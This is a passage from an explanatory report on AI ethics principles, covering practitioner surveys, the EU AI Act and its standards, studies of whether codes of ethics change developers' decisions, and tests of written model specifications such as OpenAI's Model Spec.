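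The practitioners were more likely than the public to describe themselves as liberal (52% compared with 26%). Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of the profession.

Later surveys differ on how highly practitioners rank fairness. Deng and colleagues compared four surveys of practitioners, including this one. They report that privacy ranked first in all four, but that fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two (Jakesch in 2022 and Khan in 2023) and below reliability, safety and accountability in the other two (Pant in 2024 and Olson in 2025). They attribute this variation to differences in samples and settings.

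The principles developers prioritize depend heavily on the setting. In *AI Where It Matters* (2025), developers chose five of eight principles for the AI tools they use in their own work. Reliability and safety came first, chosen by 85%, followed by privacy and security at 77%, while only 32% chose fairness. This result does not contradict the earlier survey, because coding tools are seldom used to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan.

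Members of the public do not always rank some principles above others. Kieslich (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, surveyed 1,099 people in Germany about a system for detecting tax fraud. They largely considered seven principles, including fairness, privacy and accuracy, equally important. This resembles the EU expert group's rule and would also leave the tax office without a ranking to use when two principles conflict.

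Organisations that write lists also have different priorities. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, examined 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019. About 93% of the public bodies' guidelines mentioned explainability, compared with 50% of the companies'. Freedom appeared in 71% of the public bodies' guidelines and none of the companies'. Mentions are only a rough measure of priorities, but a bank that borrowed a company's list might not notice when a conflict involves freedom.

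A team can learn from surveys like these that its own ranking is unusual, but as Jakesch and colleagues accept, surveys cannot show that the most popular ranking is right, especially when the majority would not be harmed by it.

### How do teams decide?

Researchers have rarely watched teams settle conflicts between requirements. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, three observed practitioners at work, and two ran controlled experiments. Most of the evidence therefore comes from practitioners' own accounts of their decisions.

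Roberts and Zarrin (2026), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents. Each discussed three invented cases from manufacturing, such as an agent that schedules workers' shifts in a way that disadvantages one group. The researchers designed the cases so that the 12 values from the survey by Jakesch and colleagues would conflict, but most participants rarely mentioned those values. Many reasoned from the law, company policy or the demands of their jobs.

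Roberts and Zarrin sorted the answers into three kinds of reasoning. Some participants left the decision to the customer as long as it was legal. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" Others looked for a technical safeguard, such as requiring a human to make the final decision. A third group appealed to morality, like the product manager who said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong." Most participants used the same kind of reasoning in most cases, so the outcome of a conflict may depend on who is involved in the decision. Eleven interviews about hypothetical cases cannot establish how common each kind is.

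Some teams may not notice that they are choosing between requirements. Sanderson and colleagues write that many developers are unaware of the tensions, and that without a company policy individuals tend to settle them case by case, according to their own knowledge and preferences. Other teams choose in a way that hides the conflict. Deng and colleagues cite 2023 research by Balayn and others in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then justified the model with the ones they picked. The bank could also hide the conflict by reporting that 80% of its flags are correct in both groups and leaving out the false positive rates.

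Teams can also avoid a conflict by working on only some of the requirements. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) reports that just over half of the machine learning projects it covers dealt with transparency and explainability. None dealt with privacy, fairness, and security and safety as well.

Deadlines and budgets often settle the remaining conflicts. More than 120 of the studies in the review by Deng and colleagues report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners often have to fit their checks into schedules set by product teams, and managers push back when a check would cost money or delay a launch. If comparing error rates across groups takes three weeks and the bank launches its loan tool in one, the tool goes out before the comparison is finished, even though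 no one decided that speed mattered more than fairness.

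## What happens to a list when it becomes law or a technical standard?

When lawmakers turn a list of principles into law, they have to close the list by deciding which duties apply, to which systems and from what date. Both the companies that face fines and the authorities need to know what counts as compliance. The EU expert group could leave its list of seven requirements open because nobody would be fined for failing to meet a requirement it had left out.

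The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies most of its duties only to "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of products such as medical devices or systems for one of the uses listed in Annex III. One of those uses is judging whether people are creditworthy, so the bank's loan model is high-risk. Articles 9 to 15 contain most of the requirements for such systems. A large company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

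Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and some on the deployer, which uses it. The bank is both, because it builds its loan model for its own staff.

### From seven requirements to binding duties

*Recital 27*, in the Act's preamble (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), lists all seven requirements, but as "non-binding ethical principles". A recital explains a law and can help a court interpret it, but creates no duties. Recital 27 summarises six of the requirements and only names the seventh, accountability. It also describes fairness narrowly, as avoiding discrimination and unfair bias that EU or national law already prohibits. A loan model that is unfair to people who have recently moved house could violate the EU Guidelines and still meet this description of fairness.

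The table compares the requirements with the binding duties. It uses the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, *Article 10* and *Article 14*, and the Act itself for the rest.

| EU requirement | Main duties for high-risk systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system (Article 14) | Oversight is a duty; applicants' own agency gets little protection |
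| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | A duty |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable and representative data (10) | Data governance is a duty; privacy remains a matter for data protection law |
| Transparency | Documentation, logs and instructions for use (11 to 13) | A duty, mainly towards deployers and authorities |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checking data for bias and reducing it (10) | Reducing bias is a duty; diverse teams and consultation are voluntary |
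| Societal and environmental well-being | None in Articles 9 to 15 | Mostly voluntary |
| Accountability | Documentation and logs (11 and 12) | Keeping records is a duty; redress is weaker |

Human oversight has become much more definite. The bank must design its tool so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, watch for relying on it too much, and override any result. Software that let nobody approve a flagged loan would break this rule. But the bank can still choose whether officers see the tool's estimate before or after they form a first view. The Act is more exact about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

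The instructions for use go to the bank, as deployer, so a refused applicant must rely on other parts of the Act. The bank must tell her that it uses the system, and she can ask it to explain the system's role in the decision. She can also complain to a public authority, but Articles 9 to 15 don't create an office that can reverse the refusal. Deployers must keep a system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. This rule sets a minimum but no maximum, so it only partly settles the conflict between accountability and privacy.

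At least one familiar omission has carried over into the law. Article 10 requires providers to manage data labelling, but only for the quality of the data, so they do not have to know what the labellers earned.

### What happened to well-being

Environmental protection is one of the aims in the Act's first recital, yet Articles 9 to 15 contain no duty to protect the environment. *Energy and resource efficiency*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes three weaker instruments. Providers of general-purpose models must document how much energy their models consume, and can estimate this from computing resources if the figure is unknown. The European Commission has also requested standards on saving energy, which the standards bodies have yet to deliver. The third instrument is voluntary codes of conduct.

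*Article 95*, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what such codes might cover, including the environment, diverse development teams, stakeholder participation, the protection of vulnerable people, and applicable elements of the EU Guidelines. The codes should have clear objectives and indicators, but no company has to adopt a code. The bank can therefore ignore the electricity its loan model uses without breaching Articles 9 to 15.

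Elsewhere, the Act keeps part of the societal side by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public safety. This requirement doesn't apply to the bank's model, which is far too small, even if its refusals cut a whole district off from credit.

### How the Act stays partly open

Article 9 backs up the other duties. Throughout a system's life, providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and reduce them until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, a group that most earlier lists had neglected.

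This resembles a residual entry such as "any other serious harm", but it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. The lender that profits from late fees could argue that any harm comes from its business, not from the design of its model. The Article also doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or on what scale.

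Before using its model, the bank must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The bank has to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, and what it will do if that harm occurs. These are open questions, so a careful team could use them to raise a problem that no article mentions.

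The list of high-risk uses can grow too. The Commission reviews it every year and can add a use that is about as risky as those already listed, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. But the new use has to belong to one of eight existing areas, such as education, employment or essential services. A chatbot that persuades the bank's customers to borrow more might fit under essential services. A companion chatbot probably fits none of the eight, so the legislators would have to amend the Act to cover it.

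These powers can also reduce protection. In July 2026, legislators amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation lets the Commission limit some duties for products where other EU laws protect people at least as well. It also weakened the rule on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

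### Red lines return

After the expert group's dispute over red lines, the 2019 Guidelines included none, but the Act has banned eight practices since February 2025. The table shows how the Act treats the four subjects on Metzinger and Bergmann's list.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the Act |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | No rule, because the Act excludes purely military systems |
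| State scoring of citizens | A ban that also covers companies, if the scoring leads to disproportionate treatment or to harm in an unrelated setting |
| Automatic identification of people by their faces | A ban on real-time use by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people |
| AI systems that operate in disguise | No general ban, but people must know that they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious |

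None of the four became an unconditional ban. The Act does prohibit some practices not on that list, such as inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.

The Digital Omnibus added bans on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The EU Guidelines already covered both under prevention of harm, but nobody could fine a company for violating that principle.

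Even these bans require judgement. A provider that does not intend its system to make such material breaks the ban only if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The legislators explain at length what counts as realistic and which safeguards might be adequate, so a red line can leave borderline cases unsettled, like Hart's rule about vehicles in the park.

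### How standards turn duties into tests

Many of the duties are still too general to test. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply the missing detail. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in 2021. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for the committee, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

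A finished standard gains legal force only when the Commission approves it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to prove that its system breaks the law. Suppose following a standard meant testing the bank's model on 5,000 past applications and reporting both error rates for each group. The bank could run the test and file the results without having to work out for itself how to measure accuracy. It could also ignore the standard, but would then have to show in some other way that its model complies with the law.

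The European Commission reviews draft standards against a checklist, which it described in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product, not for the competence or resources of the company behind it. These criteria suit accuracy better than human oversight, which depends on whether a person, such as a loan officer, is paying attention.

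Researchers have few established tests to offer the committee. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) draws on 63 publications about evaluating the seven EU requirements. It found that fairness had the most developed measures and that surveys of the other six requirements offered few developed criteria. But several fairness measures conflict with each other, so the committee would still have to choose among them.

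Some legal terms may be impossible to test. To check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group, the bank may need data on ethnicity, which EU law specially protects. The Act resolves this conflict between fairness and privacy by allowing the bank to use the data where "strictly necessary". The bank can do so only if other data would not work, and it must restrict access to the ethnicity data and delete it after correcting the bias. James Davenport, who leads the working group on data, explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* why the group had not standardised this permission. He asked how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary", and invited help.

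### Late standards and new dates

The committee's work has taken much longer than planned. The Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that members struggled to agree on what the standards should cover. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an AI standards consortium, describes heated debates among hundreds of experts about working methods and who could take part. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not yet cited any standards for the Act. It expected CEN and CENELEC to publish the first ones that year, and it would then have to review them.

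This delay helped postpone the law's duties for systems like the loan model, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed linking the start to the availability of support such as standards, but the legislators chose fixed dates. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators' reasons included the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

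Systems in use before the new date do not have to meet the new duties unless their design changes significantly. If the bank launches its model in November 2027, it may avoid those duties for years. If it then retrains the model, its lawyers would have to decide whether that is a significant design change, which is a version of AlgorithmWatch's earlier question about whether a retrained AI system is still the same system.

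### Certainty, box-ticking and who decides

The digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a staff member in the expert group, called for binding rules as soon as the EU Guidelines appeared. In *Laying down the law on AI*, it warned that people can dismiss the violation of an ethical principle as collateral damage, whereas human rights law has institutions to enforce it. Access Now accepted that open ethical reflection has a place, but only after companies have met their legal duties. It wanted companies to know "what boxes need to be ticked in all situations".

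The legislators postponed the high-risk duties because they concluded that companies would struggle to comply without more precise instructions, which supports Access Now's point about clarity. The postponement also shows a weakness in closing a list this way, since a slow committee can delay protection for everyone.

Critics of closure fear that companies will do what the standard requires and stop thinking. The loan model gives them some grounds, because the bank may assess its own compliance without an outside inspector. Risk management is also one of the ten subjects for standards. If the Commission cites a standard on it, the bank could be presumed to have met Article 9, the most open duty, by following a fixed procedure. Whether companies will behave like this is still unknown, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

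The other complaint is that standards bodies make value choices that belong to elected lawmakers. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards, and that the public could not find out who the experts worked for. The Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical knowledge. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

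Outsiders cannot easily check that figure because the Commission holds no official statistics, the membership list omits employers, and the code of conduct restricts members from revealing each other's affiliations. Participation is also uneven. Consumer representatives have experts in every working group, while the environmental coalition seemed to be following the work without joining the technical discussions.

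The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2025). That clears the Commission of mishandling the process but doesn't answer the objection about values. If a standard names one measure of fairness, the committee has decided which applicants will be harmed by the tool's mistakes. If the standard lets the bank choose the measure, it provides much less certainty.

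The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this right does not cover drafts or meeting minutes. A refused applicant could therefore find out which measure the committee chose, but probably not who argued for it.

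## Do lists of principles change what practitioners do?

Lists of principles have probably helped make developers aware of the ethical problems AI can cause. There is much less evidence that a list changes what they build. Very few researchers have compared people who had a list with people who did not.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives the best-known reason to doubt that lists of principles change much in practice. The AI lists resemble the four principles of biomedical ethics, which influence medical training, hospital policy and research rules. Mittelstadt argues that medicine's principles worked with the help of other supports that AI development lacks.

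### What medicine has besides principles

Mittelstadt names four differences between the two fields.

- Common aims and fiduciary duties. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health, and their profession requires them to act in each patient's best interests. An AI company owes its main fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and its developers have no equivalent of a patient.
- Professional history and norms. Medicine has worked out what makes a good doctor over centuries, often after scandals. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, concentrated on professional conduct and on doing patients good. Later versions give more weight to patients' own choices and cover many practices in detail. Codes for software engineers are short and theoretical by comparison.
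- Proven methods. Ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies turn medical principles into working rules, then revise the rules when they fail. AI developers have no tested equivalent.
- Accountability. Medical bodies can punish doctors for misconduct, while software engineers usually need no licence.

These differences lead to four predictions. When a principle conflicts with a company's commercial interests, the company will usually put those interests first. Giving developers a code of ethics will do little to change their choices. Products will keep falling short of the lists, even if people publish many tools for applying them. And practitioners will pay most attention to the principles that the law enforces.

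Medicine has never relied on principles alone, so it isn't a clean test of what they can do. The Hippocratic tradition did not prevent the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study, and the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out principles for research on people, came only in response to that scandal and others. Mittelstadt also notes that high-level principles rarely feature explicitly in clinical decisions. Doctors mostly follow hospital policies that already take the principles into account. If a list of principles alone does little for a software team, it may do about as little for a doctor who has no such policies to follow.

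### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code does this. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States and asked each to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer.

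The researchers told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions that programmers had asked online or from an earlier study. For each dilemma, participants could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure.

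The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 dilemmas. The table shows how many participants chose the more dubious action in two dilemmas that resembled real scandals, Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests and a dispute over files an engineer took home from the self-driving car company Waymo.

| Choice | Students with the code | Students without it | Professionals with the code | Professionals without it |
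|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Copy company data to a personal drive | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 (3%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

The code group had the code in front of them, and two in five professionals were still willing to write the cheating software.

The result is striking, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If a dilemma evenly divided the professionals who hadn't seen the code, a rough calculation suggests that the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting the code's influence only if it changed the answers of at least 27 people in every 100. The control group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder. It provides little evidence about companies where nobody mentions ethics. Finally,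 it measured what people said they would do, in a few minutes and with no manager or deadline to worry about.

Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions and two that found no effect. They modelled their own study on one of those two, a study of business students. The prediction about codes has therefore passed this test, but the test was not a demanding one.

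Knowing about a real scandal did seem to matter. After the questionnaire, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen case. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a list might work better if each entry described a case in which someone ignored it and what happened next.

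### What changed in companies after 2019

The most complete account of practice is a review by Deng and colleagues of 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. In studies from before 2023, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as part of their work. Some discovered biases "by happenstance" or raised them in casual conversations at work. One company told its staff to respond to public calamities and, ideally, avoid them.

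Later studies describe more organised practices. Companies have created jobs for specialists in responsible AI, and some teams routinely test for bias, starting when they define the problem the system should solve. A few employers count good documentation towards their staff's performance targets. Most comparisons between earlier and later studies involve different people at different companies, but one researcher, Vaast, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

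Other problems have hardly changed. More than 120 of the studies found that practitioners, including people whose job was responsible AI, lacked the training they needed. In one study, developers who wanted to remove a bias against one sex deleted the column for sex from the data. With a loan model, for example, an applicant's purchases could still indicate their sex, so the bias could remain and become harder to measure.

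Support from employers is also weak. Responsible AI teams are short of staff, and their members often do work beyond their own roles, which Deng and colleagues link to burnout. The problem is worst at start-ups, which are trying to survive and have no specialists. These findings, and the low priority that most of the studies report for responsible AI work, are good evidence for the prediction that commercial interests usually prevail.

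Practitioners also complain that the available guidance doesn't fit their work. More than 100 studies report that it is too abstract. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, companies struggled to apply guidelines from large technology firms, mostly because the guidelines did not match the stages in which teams develop AI. Nineteen of the 161 studies proposed something made for a particular use, industry or stage.

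It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to lists. Over the same years, data protection law took effect, newspapers reported scandals, customers began to ask questions and free software for testing fairness became better known. Some progress has even come in areas the lists barely cover. For example, several teams have tried better pay and mental health support for the workers who label their data. Only controlled experiments could separate these causes, and the review found just two such experiments.

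The sample has other gaps. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, and few covered generative AI or the companies that develop the most advanced models. People who agree to be interviewed about responsible AI may care about it more than their colleagues do. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which publishes one of the toolkits they discuss, though they are frank about companies' failings.

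### What developers build and document

Products and documents provide evidence that doesn't depend on practitioners' accounts of themselves. The OECD keeps an online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, sorted by the aims they serve. It had 938 entries in July 2025, according to *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 24 were quality marks, which certify that a system or organisation meets certain criteria.

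Transparency has the most tools, followed by fairness and robustness. Explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability have few. Most tools are technical (such as software that measures bias) or procedural (such as checklists), and training materials are the rarest kind. The quality marks mainly cover testing a finished system and monitoring it in use. They cover planning and data collection much less, although mistakes are easiest to fix at those stages.

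The catalogue suggests that listing a problem doesn't ensure it gets attention. Explainability and security have been on the main lists for years, and the environment has been an EU requirement since 2019, yet all three have few tools. The classification may exaggerate the shortage of explainability tools, because the OECD has a separate category for transparency and Papademas and colleagues used its labels unchanged.

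A catalogue also lists only the tools that exist, and the people who need them may never hear of them. Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, surveyed or interviewed 34 practitioners. Most of those interviewed said they lacked tools for the late stages of development, where the quality marks concentrate, and they also wanted practical guidelines for the whole process. A company may learn from a certificate what an auditor will check, while its engineers still lack the tools and guidance to do the work.

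A model card is a short document that developers publish with an AI model to explain what it does, how well it works and what its limits are. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares ten cards with 26 guidelines and three documentation templates, and uses them all to list 43 things that a model's documentation could cover.

| Source | How many of the 43 it covers |
|---|---|
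| The EU expert group's assessment list (ALTAI) | 34 |
| The original model card template | 20 |
| Five cards that earlier researchers had praised, taken together | 13 |
| Five cards of popular models, taken together | 11 |

All ten cards describe the quality of the data, the training or the results, and nearly all explain what the model is for. None explains how the model produces its output, how a person could override it, or how the developers tested it for bias. One card names a group of developers to contact. If the bank wanted to build a customer chatbot on one of these models, it could learn a good deal from the card about the model's performance, but almost nothing about whether the model treats groups of customers differently.

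Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers treat the cards partly as marketing. A team can test for bias without writing about it, and some questions about oversight make more sense for a complete system than for a model on its own, so the numbers do not prove neglect. Ten cards is a small sample, but half came from a set that researchers had singled out as good, so typical cards are unlikely to be much better. The catalogue and the cards support Mittelstadt's prediction that having many tools would not close the gap between the lists and the products.

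### Where ethical concerns get lost

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that people work out what a principle means while they are choosing data and categories, and that an ethical concern can disappear at several points along the way. They agree that many concerns never reach the product, but they think the common description of a gap between principles and practice is too simple because it assumes that principles are finished before anyone applies them.

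In interviews, 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking gave examples that show four ways a concern can get lost. The interviewees work in law enforcement, business, research and support for survivors.

- Nobody notices it. One participant looked for signs of trafficking in visa, travel and financial records. Asked whether using demographic data could lead to racial profiling, this person had nothing to add.
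- Something else outweighs it. A participant who sells technology to companies said that "we still need to drive revenue first".
- Nobody can act on it, or everyone leaves it to others. A developer wanted to spend time with the people who would use a tool for detecting forced labour at sea, but had neither the money nor the contacts. Another developer held that ethics was a matter for whoever applied the technology.
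- It shapes a system that doesn't last. Some tools stopped when the staff who ran them left.

Ethics training might help developers who don't know what to do, but it wouldn't help those who already know and lack the resources to do it.

The study also complicates Mittelstadt's point about common aims. All the participants wanted to stop exploitation, but they disagreed about what that required and what "privacy" meant. The designers of a chatbot for possible victims saw any record of a conversation as a danger because an abuser might be watching, so they built it without user accounts, gave it a button for leaving quickly, and made each session reset after two idle hours. An investigator who worked with data from the dark web thought that people who exploit others have no right to privacy, and wanted to use every trace they left. The task may be easier in medicine because a doctor usually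 has one patient whose interests come first, whereas an investigator's data can include victims, suspects and people who have nothing to do with trafficking.

Fourteen interviews in an unusual field cannot show how often concerns disappear at each point. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, found some of the same losses in ordinary companies. They interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK and sorted many of the answers by the seven EU requirements. Twelve of the 15 were aware of bias and its cultural effects, but six reported a lack of systematic testing for it. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and 13 said that companies were rushing to introduce AI without properly considering the risks.

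### Attention, words, leverage and decisions

A list can affect practitioners in at least four ways. It can draw their attention to a problem, give them shared words for it, give them leverage inside their company, and change what they decide.

The best-supported effect of lists of principles is that they make practitioners more aware of responsible AI. In several of the interview studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said they first realised that responsible AI mattered when their company introduced a policy on it. Australian practitioners traced their awareness to their government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles. Others said a Google guidebook for designers showed them risks to customers that they had overlooked. These are self-reports, and practitioners may credit a list while forgetting other influences, such as a news story. But similar accounts come from many separate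 studies and from different countries, and Mittelstadt also accepts that principles raise awareness.

Lists have clearly spread a vocabulary, since companies, regulators and researchers all speak of fairness, transparency and accountability, but it is less clear that they mean the same things. Baldassarre and colleagues included definitions based on the EU Guidelines in their survey so that participants would understand each term the same way, which suggests that they couldn't take a common understanding for granted five years after the Guidelines appeared. A participant in the trafficking study complained that people in the field "just speak words like accountability" to get funding. Product managers and lawyers still struggle to turn principles into instructions that engineers can follow, and engineers struggle to explain fairness test results to them. Mittelstadt worries that shared words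 can make this worse, because two teams that both promise fairness may not discover that they disagree until they have built something.

A list gives an employee leverage when it makes it easier to win an argument with a manager, and most of that leverage comes from the law. Practitioners often win support for responsible AI by pointing to the risk of breaking a regulation, and companies have created policies and jobs in expectation of laws that did not yet apply. Participants in the study by Baldassarre and colleagues agreed most with two reasons for caring about trustworthy AI: avoiding legal violations and improving quality. The principle they had encountered most often in their projects was privacy (20 of 34), which European law has protected for years, and the one they had encountered least was fairness (13). These findings fit the prediction that practitioners attend most to what the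 law enforces.

A voluntary list may still give practitioners some leverage if the company backs it. One researcher in the trafficking study could refuse to share victims' data with the police because the unit's official task was protection. Someone with the same principle in a unit without that task could have found it harder to refuse. The evidence for leverage is therefore fairly good for laws and official mandates, but limited for lists backed by neither.

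The evidence is weakest for the claim that lists change decisions. The ACM experiment found no effect, and interviews are a poor way to measure how often a failed check delays or stops a launch. The most promising reports are about companies that have made their lists compulsory, with internal audits and risk limits that a product must meet before release. Such rules could well change decisions, but the person with the power to block a release would be at least as responsible for the change as the list.

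A company could easily test whether a list of principles changes what its practitioners do. For example, a bank with 20 teams that develop AI could randomly choose ten to receive the list in January and give it to the other ten in July. At the end of June, it could compare how many models each group had changed, delayed or dropped for ethical reasons. The bank could also give half of the first group an officer who can stop a launch, to find out whether the list or the authority behind it matters more.

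### Does a list do harm if nobody follows it?

Critics accuse many companies of ethics washing, or publishing principles for show. The accusation is often about motives, but it also includes the claims that the lists change nothing inside the company and that they make matters worse outside it by leading governments to think new laws are unnecessary.

Some evidence supports the first claim. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only when doing so suited the business. Practitioners worry that their reviews are turning into box-ticking. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, links the problem to the codes' lack of practical guidance, which lets organisations use ethical language without changing much.

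Bad motives are easy to confuse with concerns that get lost before they reach a product, though. Most people in the trafficking study seem to have been sincere, and many of their concerns still got lost. A company can also publish a list for its image and then find that its staff take it seriously. To tell whether a list has worked, an outsider would do better to ask what the company changed than why it published the list.

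The claim about regulation is harder to test. Mittelstadt argues that companies' public commitments give policymakers a reason not to pursue new laws. In the European Union, a law followed the EU Guidelines five years later and included all seven of their requirements in its preamble. So a list need not prevent regulation, and this one may even have contributed to the law. But a government body commissioned the EU Guidelines, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a company's own principles. Nobody knows, either, whether the law would have come sooner without them.

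Defenders of weak lists can argue that even a weak list helps the people who use it. According to research that McNamara and colleagues cite, a code gives employees a reason to refuse unethical work and lets them think about a problem before it arises. A public promise also gives journalists and customers something to hold a company to. If a bank has promised to explain its refusals, a rejected applicant who gets no explanation can quote the promise, which gives her a small advantage.

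This is a good reply unless the list replaces something stronger, such as a law, an outside audit or the budget for a testing team. Even when there is a law, companies can substitute procedures for real change. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel departments and procedures, which could exist without changing how employers treated people. Courts may then accept such procedures as evidence that a company took care. Deng and colleagues think the same may already be happening with AI, as companies set up committees and reviews that have no say over products. They suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. A bank that is sincere about its list should be able to give an example, such as a model it delayed.

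## What do tests of written principles for AI models show about gaps?

AI companies write principles for their models as well as for their staff. The principles for models affect behaviour more directly than a list for developers does, because the companies use them in training. They are also easier to test, because a model can work through far more cases than a person could. Researchers gave AI models 300,000 invented dilemmas, and the answers helped them find contradictions and unclear wording in a long, detailed set of principles.

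### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI has published its principles since 2024 in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document's core as a chain of command, which determines whose instructions prevail when those of OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. A small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, applies to everyone. Most other entries are defaults that developers and users can change. If a bank builds a customer chatbot on an OpenAI model, for example, it can choose a formal tone but can't switch off the rule against helping someone make a bomb.

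OpenAI's Model Spec includes worked examples for difficult points. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI wants the Model Spec to be a complete list of the high-level policies that matter for evaluating a model, but does not claim that anyone can write down everything important.

Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Model Spec is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company calls the final authority on its vision for its model Claude. Anthropic names Claude as the document's main audience, while OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people.

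### A test with 300,000 conflicts

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested the April 2025 Model Spec in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025). They reasoned that a gap in such a text affects training. In one common method, a model grades answers against the written principles, and developers use the grades to adjust the model they are training. If two principles conflict, the grades will be inconsistent, and models trained on the same text may learn to behave differently.

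The researchers started with 3,307 values that earlier work had identified in Claude's conversations with users, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. Because neutral questions are easy to answer blandly, they also created versions in which the user clearly leans towards one value. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests. The researchers identified 300,000 of these as different enough to draw different behaviour from the models.

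In one request, someone about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely save 50% on IT costs. A model can write the paragraph as asked, or protect the business from a promise that may be false.

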